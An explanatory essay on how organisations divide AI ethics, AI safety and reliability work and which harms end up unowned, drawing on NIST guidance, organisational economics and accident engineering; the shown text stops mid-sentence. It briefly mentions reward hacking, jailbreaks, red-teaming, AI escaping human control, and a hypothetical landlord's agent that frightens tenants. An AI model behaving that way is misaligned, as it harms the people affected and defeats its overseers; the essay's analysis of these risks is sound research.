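# Which risks go unowned when organisations separate AI ethics from AI safety

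## Ethics teams, safety teams and the ownership of risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) hiring tool can mark down women, a chatbot can give a user instructions for making a poison, and a medical model can fail on patients unlike those in its training data. Organisations that build or use AI systems often split the work of preventing such harms between offices. One office handles AI ethics, which covers fairness, rights, consent, accountability and social effects. Another handles AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. A separate group of test engineers often handles reliability, meaning whether a system performs as specified under the conditions of its use. "Responsible AI" is the umbrella name for company and government programmes that cover some mix of these areas.

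Separating ethics and safety teams makes practical sense, since few people know both discrimination law and chemical weapons. But a harm may go unowned because it falls outside every team's mandate (the written or accepted list of its responsibilities), or because it falls within two mandates and each team assumes the other is handling it.

### AI ethics, AI safety and reliability

The word "safety" causes the most trouble. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias and privacy violations. They also show that many researchers and institutions use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, such as large-scale terrorism or the loss of human control over AI agents more capable than people. The phrase "AI safety" has had this narrow sense since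 it was first used.

Safety also has an older meaning in engineering, where safety engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely each one is and work out how to remove or contain it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, summarises this tradition, in which a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. The system here includes the operators, the work instructions and the surroundings as well as the software.

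Engineers have long warned against confusing reliability with safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of a face recognition system that works perfectly for people who use it to persecute a minority, which makes it highly reliable but unsafe. Safety does not require high reliability either. In the paper's aviation example, weather models are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews correct the forecast with live measurements and train for sudden changes.

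How safety is defined affects who can own it. Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 review by 96 experts, which defines safety mainly by a model's outputs. Under that definition, the safety team at the developer (the organisation that builds the system) can look after safety more or less alone. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to the whole arrangement in which people use the model. If so, much of it lies with the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), where the developer's safety team may have no access.

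### What the teams do in a week

*AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary guide to managing AI risk, lists tasks that give a fair picture of an ethics team's work. Staff evaluate models for bias and write up the results. They examine privacy risks, estimate a system's effects on particular groups before launch, and run channels for users to report problems or appeal decisions. A week might include a review meeting about a new feature, some statistical analysis, a few interviews with people the system affects, and a memo recommending a change that the product team may reject.

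At an AI laboratory the safety team spends more of its time attacking the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe evaluations that test whether a model can produce hate speech or instructions for synthesising dangerous compounds, and red-teaming, in which staff pose as malicious users. Other safety researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its answers, remove dangerous material from training data, or build filters for a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Some work on how to supervise a system when the supervisor lacks the knowledge to check its answers, a problem that barely exists in other industries. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question in front of a human judge.

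Test engineers have the most settled routine. They assemble test data that resembles the conditions of use, measure errors, document the method and keep monitoring after launch. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods from reliability and safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers examine each part of a system to work out how it could fail and what would result. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they map who or what controls each process and what feedback those controllers get, without using failure rates, because an accident can happen even when every part works.

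The lists overlap in places. Hate speech, for example, is a standard item for safety evaluators and an obvious concern for ethics staff. Other harms are harder to assign. New York City launched a chatbot to explain the law to businesses, and it gave wrong answers that put workers' and tenants' rights at risk. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society raised this example at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025). The case involved a reliability fault and a threat to people's rights, but nothing that looks like a catastrophe. Which team would have handled it depends on the wording of their mandates.

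### How the work came to be separate

Both fields took their present shape from the mid-2010s, according to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI*, but their origins differ. AI safety in its catastrophic sense goes back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In 2016 a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned part of that concern into a research programme for machine learning. The programme had five problems, including harmful side effects and "reward hacking", where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success (Roytburg and Miller, 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*).

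Much of the recruiting and funding for AI safety ran through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its resources. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace how web forums, career advice and prize competitions drew students in. They also describe how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums in 2022, shortly before the exchange that supplied the money went bankrupt.

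AI ethics grew out of the social study of science and technology, critical theory and applied ethics, and it grew faster as systems already in use began to cause harms that researchers could document. Its two main conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), both date from 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its newest results often come out as preprints and blog posts. People in the two fields therefore tend to read different work and apply to different funders, and they seldom write together, as Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship confirms.

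Companies inherited the division between AI ethics and AI safety when they hired people from the two fields. Between about 2016 and 2019 many technology firms, including Microsoft and Google in 2018, published ethical principles for AI. Principles about fairness and transparency gave firms a reason to appoint staff who could apply them. AI laboratories meanwhile set up technical safety teams. In October 2017 DeepMind (2017), a London laboratory owned by Google, announced a research unit on ethics and society that would bring in the humanities, the social sciences and civil society. That December DeepMind (2017) also described its "established technical safety team", whose job was to make sure that people could depend on future systems and keep control of them. The two units had different staff and worked on different questions.

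Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for an arrangement in which one group works on fairness, the other works on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and nobody works out how the two interact. They warn that issues at the intersection can then "fall through the cracks". Their argument is about research communities and their data are papers, which cannot show whether any company failed to prevent a harm for this reason.

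### The objection to two camps

Some scholars reject the idea that AI ethics and AI safety are two camps. That idea became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who were also worried about AI criticised the letter for neglecting harms the industry was already causing, and the press presented the disagreement as a dispute between two sides.

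Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, accept that the ethics and safety camps really do differ, above all over how likely AI is to escape human control. But they object that the two stereotyped camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people, such as security professionals, open-source developers and regulators. Someone's view on open models or corporate power does not follow from their view on extinction. Reserving "safety" for extinction also misleadingly implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Bo and colleagues needed four groups (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) to sort the 93 researchers in their survey. Usage also changes over time. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an AI researcher recalls a colleague who works on alignment but "not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks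 that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

Bristow and colleagues think the gap between AI ethics and AI safety is smaller than it looks. In *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender instead objects to talk of a schism because it implies that the two were once a whole, which she says they never were.

The objection is weaker for organisations than for research fields. An org chart divides responsibilities whether or not the people on either side form a camp, and a harm can go unowned between two offices whose staff agree about everything. Rejecting the two camps doesn't require merging the offices, and Bristow and colleagues themselves suggest giving different teams different concerns within one shared framework. But the objection does rule out guessing a team's duties from its name. An "ethics" office may or may not be responsible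 for privacy, depending on its mandate.

### Four parts of ownership

Mandates are only the beginning, though. A risk owner, as the term is used here, is a person or unit that has the charge of looking for a risk, can measure it, can change or stop the system, and answers for the outcome. A risk is unowned if nobody holds at least one of those four parts. This is a working definition and has no legal force, but each part has a counterpart in NIST's guide:

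- Looking: the organisation documents who is responsible for finding and managing AI risks.
- Measuring: it tracks the risks it has found, and records any that it will not or cannot measure.
- Stopping or changing: it assigns responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.
- Answering: its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

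NIST spreads the four parts of risk ownership across separate entries in a long list and lets organisations choose which to adopt. A firm can therefore adopt three in good faith and miss the fourth. Different units can hold different parts. An ethics office can monitor a risk while an engineering team has the power to shut the system down, and the risk is still fully owned, provided the two communicate.

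### A hospital triage model

A hypothetical hospital buys a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, using their vital signs and the note a nurse types on arrival. The notes are shorter for patients who need an interpreter, and the model ranks those patients too low. Seriously ill people who do not speak the local language may therefore wait too long.

The department sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, 200 of whom need an interpreter. The model flags 95% of the urgent patients who don't need an interpreter (4,560 of 4,800) but only 70% of those who do (140 of 200). Overall it flags 94% of urgent patients (4,700 of 5,000), and the contract requires 92%. The model is therefore reliable by its specification, even though it misses 60 of the 200 urgent patients who need an interpreter.

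| Part of ownership | Who holds it on paper | Who holds it in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Ethics committee, whose mandate includes equal treatment | Ethics committee |
| Measuring | Data team, which reports accuracy every month | Nobody |
| Stopping or changing | Head of emergency medicine, who can switch the model off | Head of emergency medicine |
| Answering | Medical director, who signed the purchase | Medical director |

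Nobody is responsible for the measurement because interpreter bookings are in a different database from the triage records. The data team can compute the overall 94% but not the 70% for patients who need interpreters. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) says that accuracy measurements "may include" results for separate segments of the data, but the team can't identify this segment. An auditor who asked whether the hospital had covered unequal treatment would find a committee, a monthly report, an off switch and a signature. The ethics committee would still see only the 94%, which doesn't measure results for the patients it worries about.

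Suppose someone joins the two databases and finds the 70% figure. Someone has then taken on the measuring, but the committee may still have no way to act on the result. If the vendor has gone out of business, nobody can retrain the model, and if the hospital's rules allow staff to switch it off only during technical faults, nobody can stop it for being unfair.

The last part tends to fail after the event. If a patient dies in the waiting room, the vendor can point to its instructions, which stated that the nurse makes the final decision. The hospital can say it relied on the vendor's tests, and the nurse can say they followed the ranking as trained. Real hospitals have not settled who is responsible in such cases. David Bates of Harvard University told the National Academies workshop that medical errors by language models raise legal concerns over who should be accountable. Dobbe borrows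 the term "moral crumple zone" for the habit of blaming the user nearest to the accident, who often had the least power to prevent it.

The cheapest remedy may lie outside the model. A rule that a nurse rechecks everyone in the waiting room every half hour would catch many of the 60, even if the model stayed just as unreliable. This is an example of Dobbe's engineering point. The head of emergency medicine is best placed to make that rule, and belongs to neither an ethics team nor a safety team.

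### Four arrangements

Organisations divide the parts of ownership in four main ways, and many combine them. The first, which DeepMind used in 2017, is to have separate units for ethics and safety. Each unit can hire specialists and defend its own subject. This arrangement handles harms that belong partly to both units poorly. It also does badly with harms like the triage error, which one unit sees as an ordinary reliability problem and the other as a statistical problem for someone else.

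A single central function puts the whole range of risks under one person. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued at the National Academies workshop that every organisation building or integrating AI that could cause harm should have a chief AI officer, who would understand the technology and its risks and know what other expertise to call in. Bates praised the health-care company Kaiser Permanente for having one and for cataloguing its AI systems. Such an officer is the obvious person to hold the fourth part, but also needs staff and powers that don't come with the title in order to measure and stop things.

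Embedding means moving ethics or safety staff and duties from a separate team into the teams that build models or products. It puts the people who look for risks close to those who can change the system, but it can also leave the embedded staff outranked. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described to the workshop a group of data scientists who worked closely with users, had less authority than others on a mixed team, and had to compromise on practices they thought important. NIST's guide supports both embedding and some separation, since it calls for risk management at every stage of the work and for regular assessments involving experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

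Outside oversight gives some parts of risk ownership to a regulator, an auditor or another body the organisation does not control. Cummings wanted a government entity to oversee any AI application that can injure or kill, and Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University pointed to third-party ratings and rankings as a lighter form of pressure. An outside body can examine a firm's systems and hold the firm to account afterwards. But it usually relies on the firm for measurement data, and it cannot stop the use of a system unless it has the legal power to do so.

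## The case for keeping ethics and safety separate

People who defend separate offices usually argue first that ethics and safety work need different expertise. Studying unfair hiring requires discrimination law, statistics and access to the applicants a system has turned down. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists, secure computers and staff who can think like an attacker. Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to integrate, but they describe traditions with little in common. Safety researchers, for example, have historically prioritised technical guarantees, such as good behaviour under unfamiliar conditions.

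The two fields also rely on different evidence. An ethics researcher can often interview someone whom a system has already harmed, while a safety researcher worried about a catastrophic loss of control must reason from laboratory tests and theory. Each may think the other's evidence is poor, so the head of a merged office who came from one field could easily underrate staff from the other. Bo and colleagues say AI safety's focus on technology has already sidelined complex social effects within that field.

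### Differentiation and integration

The business scholars Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch gave a general form of this argument in 1967. They used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives to compare the sales, production and research departments of six industrial companies. Sales dealt with the market, production with technical and economic constraints, and research with science. Lawrence and Lorsch used "differentiation" for the differences in outlook and working habits that departments develop as they adapt to such surroundings, and "integration" for the quality of collaboration between departments that have to work towards a common result. According to an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on the study, the most economically successful firms achieved both.

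Departments that think differently find it harder to agree, but a company that merges its ethics and safety offices to get cooperation may lose the specialised habits that made each office useful. Jansen (2009) argues in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* that separate units can help firms with conflicting demands keep several kinds of competence at once.

Lawrence and Lorsch studied only six firms, though, and measured success by economic performance. A company can do well financially while its products harm outsiders. Their study is therefore better evidence for having specialists than for the claim that separate offices prevent more harm.

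### What each side fears

Ethics researchers fear that a focus on catastrophic risk will draw attention away from harms already happening. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training cited a paper co-written by Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. Mitchell objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities served the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a harsher paper, which urges policymakers away from "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise".

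The crowding-out argument is that money and executives' attention are limited, and a possible disaster that could kill millions will tend to take priority over a biased loan model. In a merged office, the two would compete for funding in every budget. The UK government has since given ethics scholars more reason to worry by narrowing the remit of its AI institute.

Some safety researchers have the opposite fear. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, worried that companies would use alignment methods to build extremely cautious chatbots, and that people annoyed by them might come to think alignment was only about "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against the whole field. Stephen Casper, who quotes the passage, accepts the worry about a backlash but denies that work on threats to human survival is separate from work on nearer problems. Gyevnár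 and Kasirzadeh found a blunter call for a narrow mandate in a safety paper that rejects building machines with full moral agency: "we need our machines to be inherently stable and safe".

These statements concern public debate and research priorities, and none describes a merged office in which one subject displaced the other. But economists have worked out how that could happen even if everyone in the office means well.

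### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when it wants several things from one worker but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills.

In the model a worker spends effort t1 on one task and t2 on another. The personal cost of this effort, C(t1 + t2), depends only on the total, and each extra hour is more tiring than the last. The employer cannot see effort directly. It sees an imperfect measure of each task and pays a1 per measured unit of the first and a2 per measured unit of the second, on top of a fixed wage. The worker then chooses t1 and t2 to maximise

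a1·t1 + a2·t2 − C(t1 + t2).

Workers in the model also dislike pay that depends on luck, but the resulting loss depends on the pay rates and the noise in the measures, so it doesn't affect how they divide their time.

An extra hour on either task has the same marginal cost to the worker, C′(t1 + t2), which depends only on total hours. The worker puts effort into both tasks only if each rate equals this marginal cost, which requires a1 = a2. If a1 is higher, moving an hour from the second task to the first earns the worker an extra a1 − a2 at no added cost, so the worker keeps moving hours until the second task gets none.

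Suppose one office both runs attack tests on AI models and interviews people the models affect. An hour's work produces, on average, one test or one interview. Each employee will do 20 hours a week of this work without a bonus, and working a total of T hours has a cost to them of (T − 20)² dollars. The manager pays a bonus of $20 per test but only $12 per interview, because the number of interviews is a poor measure of what anyone learned. The employee works until the marginal cost, 2(T − 20), reaches $20, and so spends 30 hours on testing. If the $12 bonus were the only one, the employee would do 26 hours of interviews. With both bonuses available, the employee does no interviews, because an hour of interviewing earns $8 less than an hour of testing.

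Raising the interview bonus to $20 would help only if the number of interviews measured what the firm wants. Otherwise the firm would get a lot of short, useless interviews. If it has no usable measure, the interview bonus (a2) has to be zero, and the bonus on the other task (a1) must be zero too if both tasks are to get done. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is the best the employer can do, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The staff then work the 20 hours they are willing to work and divide them as the manager asks.

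Separate jobs offer a way out, as the hours for two employees show:

| Arrangement | Hours of testing | Hours of interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Merged jobs, $20 per test and $12 per interview | 60 | 0 |
| Merged jobs, fixed wage | 20 | 20 |
| Separate jobs, $20 per test for the tester and a fixed wage for the interviewer | 30 | 20 |

Compared with the fixed wage in merged jobs, separation adds 10 hours of testing without taking time from the interviews. The tester needs $100 to make up for the extra effort. If each hour is worth $20 to the firm, the gain is $100 minus whatever the firm must pay the tester for accepting a bonus that depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that, even when two workers are identical, the employer does best to give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker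 incentives and less work.

Ethics and safety staff seldom earn a bonus per test, but promotions, budgets and praise from executives can act like the bonus rates a1 and a2 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The model also gives a reason for narrow mandates. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the worker's tempting alternatives, and that removing alternatives matters more when performance is hard to measure. By that reasoning, a company might forbid managers to borrow ethics staff for testing before a launch.

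However, the model separates work that is easy to measure from work that is hard to measure, not ethics from safety. Error rates by sex and successful attacks on a chatbot are easy to measure. The slow effect of AI on a profession and the chance that a much stronger system would evade its overseers are hard to measure. An employer who followed the model strictly would put the first pair in one job and the second pair in another, so each job would include both ethics and safety work. The model also implies that both sides' fears could be justified, since in a merged office whichever subject was easier to measure would crowd out the other.

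Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model "caricatures" how employers construct jobs. It exaggerates employers' freedom to sort tasks by how measurable they are, since some tasks can't be separated. The simplified model also leaves out cases where work on one task makes the other easier. If interviews gave testers better ideas for attacks, the argument for separate jobs would be weaker. The field evidence they cite is about pay and employment, such as electronics firms' tendency to use their own sales staff where it was hard to measure what each salesperson sold. That fits the theory, but it doesn't test whether splitting jobs gets neglected work done.

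### Overlap and useful disagreement

Separate offices might also catch each other's mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft, and Landau remarked that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system". Public administrators, by contrast, treated overlap between agencies as waste.

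Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about military procurement, describes a process with 100 steps and no backups. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole process works only 36.6% of the time. Backups make a process more reliable. If two offices independently review a product and each misses 20% of its problems, only 4% get past both, and a third such office would cut that to 0.8%. Landau borrowed the general result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that adequate redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts.

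Separate ethics and safety teams are useful partly because they disagree. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that in an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected". For example, a safety team that judges a content filter by how much abuse it blocks has little reason to count the harmless posts in a minority dialect that the filter also blocks. An ethics team would count them, and the company would learn something from the resulting argument that neither team knew alone.

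The 4% figure assumes that the two offices make their mistakes independently, but a shared cause can make both fail, just as all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped in 1982 when it flew through volcanic ash. If a gap in shared data hides 10% of problems from both offices, and each still misses 20% overall, about 11% of problems get past both. The hospital with the triage model was in this position, since a second office working from the same records would have seen the same reassuring 94%.

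A second office can also make the first one less careful. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, points out that earlier work took the agencies' behaviour as given and so ignored collective action problems, in which each agency may leave the work to the other. If two offices that each used to miss 20% of problems relax until each misses 50%, and their misses are independent, together they will miss 25%, which is more than the 20% a single attentive office would miss.

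In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is never optimal to make two workers jointly responsible for a task, which seems to contradict Landau. But the model assumes that the workers' hours are interchangeable, so a second worker adds another person who bears risk without adding the second opinion that is the whole benefit in Landau's account. A company can follow both by letting two offices look for a risk and measure it while only one answers for it. Landau's argument requires the offices' mandates to overlap, because cleanly divided mandates provide no redundancy.

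### Problems that both offices decline

Two well-run offices can each correctly decide that the same problem is outside their mandate. Roytburg and Miller ask whether an AI system should attempt or refuse a goal that it cannot reach without some risk of harm. For example, a landlord might tell an AI agent to reduce unpaid rent, and the agent might find that frightening letters to tenants work best. The developer's safety office tests whether agents disobey instructions or help criminals, and this agent has followed a lawful instruction. The ethics office reviews automated decisions about people, and here the landlord chose the goal.

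The multitask model predicts that staff with any rewarded work to do will spend no extra time on a problem outside both mandates, because neither job rewards it. Giving the offices a common name is not enough to change that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that research in the mode of compartmentalized coexistence joins the two fields' concerns "mostly as a narrative device".

Defenders of separation reply that firms can keep their specialists apart and pay someone to connect them. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch* lists ways to do this, from rules and direct contact between managers to liaison roles, task forces and integrating departments. Departments that differ more need more dedicated arrangements. Ethics and safety offices differ a lot, so an occasional meeting would probably not be enough. An integrator could receive every case that either office declines,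 assign it by a deadline, and find outside help if neither office has the skills. Lawrence and Lorsch's integrators also needed a balanced outlook and a reputation as experts. Few people have that reputation in both AI ethics and AI safety, because the fields publish and recruit separately.

A company loses money when its sales and production departments cooperate badly, so its managers have a reason to notice. But if both offices decline the case of the landlord's agent and its frightening letters, the tenants are harmed and the developer may never hear about it. An integrator would therefore have to look for declined problems and have the power to assign them to an office that doesn't want them. Specialists would stay in separate offices, but one person would decide which office handles a declined problem, and that is part of what advocates of a single function want.

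## The case for one function covering both

Advocates of a single function want to merge the two offices under one head, not just put an integrator between them. Microsoft, for example, has a central Office of Responsible AI. However, most of the published argument for joining ethics and safety is about research fields. Applying it to a company also requires explaining how a divided organisation misses hazards, and the best explanation comes from safety engineering.

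### From time horizons to shared problems

In the late 2010s, writers mostly described the split as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them through their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side has practical reasons to take the other's work seriously. Policies and collaborations set up now, over privacy for instance, could affect the consequences of much stronger systems, and people working on today's problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning that long-term researchers do.

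In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, so a problem can be near on one scale and far on another. Today's data-intensive applications, for example, may gradually cause lasting changes in what people expect of privacy. A company with an ethics office for present harms and a safety office for future AI could easily leave that problem with neither. But Prunkl and Whittlestone asked only that researchers state their assumptions more clearly, and their four scales would be just as useful for writing better mandates for two offices as for justifying a single one.

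In 2023, when the UK was recruiting technical experts to a taskforce on the most advanced AI, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger responded in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that narrow technical expertise had made other products dangerous. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. In both cases the unfairness was itself a physical danger, so an office for fairness and an office for safety would each have had reason to handle it. Vallor and Luger asked for mixed teams of experts, though, which is a weaker demand than a single office.

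### How far apart the research fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that were mainly about either field. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

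The two communities are less separate than this figure implies. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 2,328 (51%) had papers matching keywords from both lists and were labelled "mixed".

Roytburg and Miller also report in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields. Their results are for authors, not papers, and show that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with very many others, and little of it comes from the division between ethics and safety.

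The study's measure of distance gives some support to the idea of a divide. Counting each shared paper as one step, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were that close, and at seven steps the gap between cross-field and same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant. The study also leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears, and co-authorship cannot show whether people read each other's work.

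Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers contain. They took all 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences since 2018, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions, and from 1 to 4 on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores sorted the papers into four modes of engagement, apart from 19 whose full text was unavailable:

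| Mode | What a paper in this mode does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither engages with the other field nor combines ideas with it | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Places the other field's concerns beside its own without examining its positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Examines disagreements and builds something that serves both fields | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Attacks the other field's framing | 32 |

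Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also includes any paper that simply never discusses the other field. For example, a mathematical proof about robust learning counts as disengaged regardless of what its author thinks of ethicists. The percentage is therefore good evidence that joint work is rare, but it does little to show that the fields are hostile to each other.

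The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model (Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check on the model.

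The list of problems that both fields study is more useful to a company. It includes models nobody can explain, badly specified requirements, benchmarks that do not measure what they should, undisclosed training data, malicious use, weak governance, and systems that meet conditions unlike those in their training data. Researchers in the two fields study different aspects of these problems. For example, when conditions change, ethics researchers check whether a system is still fair, and safety researchers check whether it still performs well.

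Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also point to safeguards that interfere with one another. Methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups, and other researchers have proved that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Such interference is probably the best argument in the research literature for joining the two functions. An ethics team and a safety team that each test only their own safeguard can both report success while the two safeguards together do harm. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared test that a model would pass only if it resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards) and met a standard of fairness between groups.

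Researchers who already bridge the fields have done little of this work. None of the 59 critical bridging papers dealt with robustness against attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers tend to be about values and governance. A merged office that drew on them could write good joint principles without ever testing whether its safeguards conflict.

Neither study observed an organisation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the study of institutions to fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists. Bo and colleagues did ask researchers how they work, and found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings the disciplines together, so researchers who never cross disciplines were probably under-represented.

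### Accidents at the boundary between controllers

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of the controls that keep a system within safe limits. In her model, people and machines control the system by issuing commands and watching the results, and managers, regulators and legislators control those people and machines in the same way. STPA, a hazard analysis method that maps who controls what, comes from this model.

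A controller needs a goal, a way to observe the system, a way to affect it, and a reasonably accurate idea of how it behaves. The first three roughly match the looking, measuring and stopping parts of risk ownership. Understanding how the system behaves is an extra requirement, and an office with a clear mandate and the power to shut the system down can easily lack it.

Leveson, drawing on the French ergonomist Jacques Leplat, notes that when two controllers look after neighbouring parts of a process, nobody may be sure who is in charge of the boundary area where the parts meet. Leplat described an iron and steel plant with frequent accidents at the boundary between its blast furnace and transport departments. When the signal showing transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, nobody repaired it because each department was waiting for the other to do so.

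In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same thing. On approach to Bangalore, the pilot of an Airbus A320 switched off his flight director, a cockpit aid, and assumed that the co-pilot would switch off the other one. The co-pilot did not, which put the aircraft in the wrong descent mode and contributed to a crash short of the runway. In Leplat's study of the steel industry, 67% of the technical incidents that caused material damage occurred where different groups worked on the same thing, although such areas were a small part of the plant's activity.

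Advocates of a single function base their organisational argument on these cases. Leveson cites a suggestion that problems at boundaries increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. If a company's ethics office reports to the legal department and its safety office reports to the head of research, their nearest common manager may be the chief executive, who is unlikely to hear that each office thinks the other is testing a chatbot's advice to teenagers. A single head of both offices would be one level up and could settle the matter quickly.

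The examples also count against Landau's case for overlapping mandates. In 1994 US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer thought she was tracking aircraft only south of a certain line, while the controller for the area north of it thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too. Two offices that both look for the same risk can make the same mistake unless someone writes down who checks what.

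However, accident investigators study boundaries that failed, and nobody has counted the ones that cause no trouble. The boundaries in these cases also separated people operating the same plant or aircraft, who were physically closer to the danger than an ethics or safety office usually is.

Two recent papers apply this kind of analysis to AI, one from the ethics side and one from the safety side. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply it to harms from systems already in use and argue that a model's scores for fairness or safety are necessary but cannot establish that the whole system is safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) applies Leveson's model to AI that escapes human control. The second paper tests the method only on a very simple control system and does not compare it with other methods. Still, ethics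 and safety staff in a joint office would have at least one working method in common.

### A 1% error rate

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a speech recognition system to take repeat prescriptions by phone. For 90% of customers, the system records the wrong medicine or dose in 0.5% of calls. The other 10% speak with a regional accent, and the system makes these errors in 5.5% of their calls. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. The specification allows 1.2%, so the system passes its reliability test.

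Of 100,000 calls, 1,000 fail, and 550 of those failures affect the 10,000 callers with the accent. The hospital with the triage model lacked the data to detect such a gap. Here the recordings are available, but still no one is responsible for the harm. The test engineers' job was to check the overall failure rate. The ethics office reviews differences by sex, ethnicity, age and disability, but not by regional accent. The safety office deals with misuse and loss of control, and the accent gap is neither.

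The average is also a bad guide to repairs. Suppose the engineers can afford only one of two improvements:

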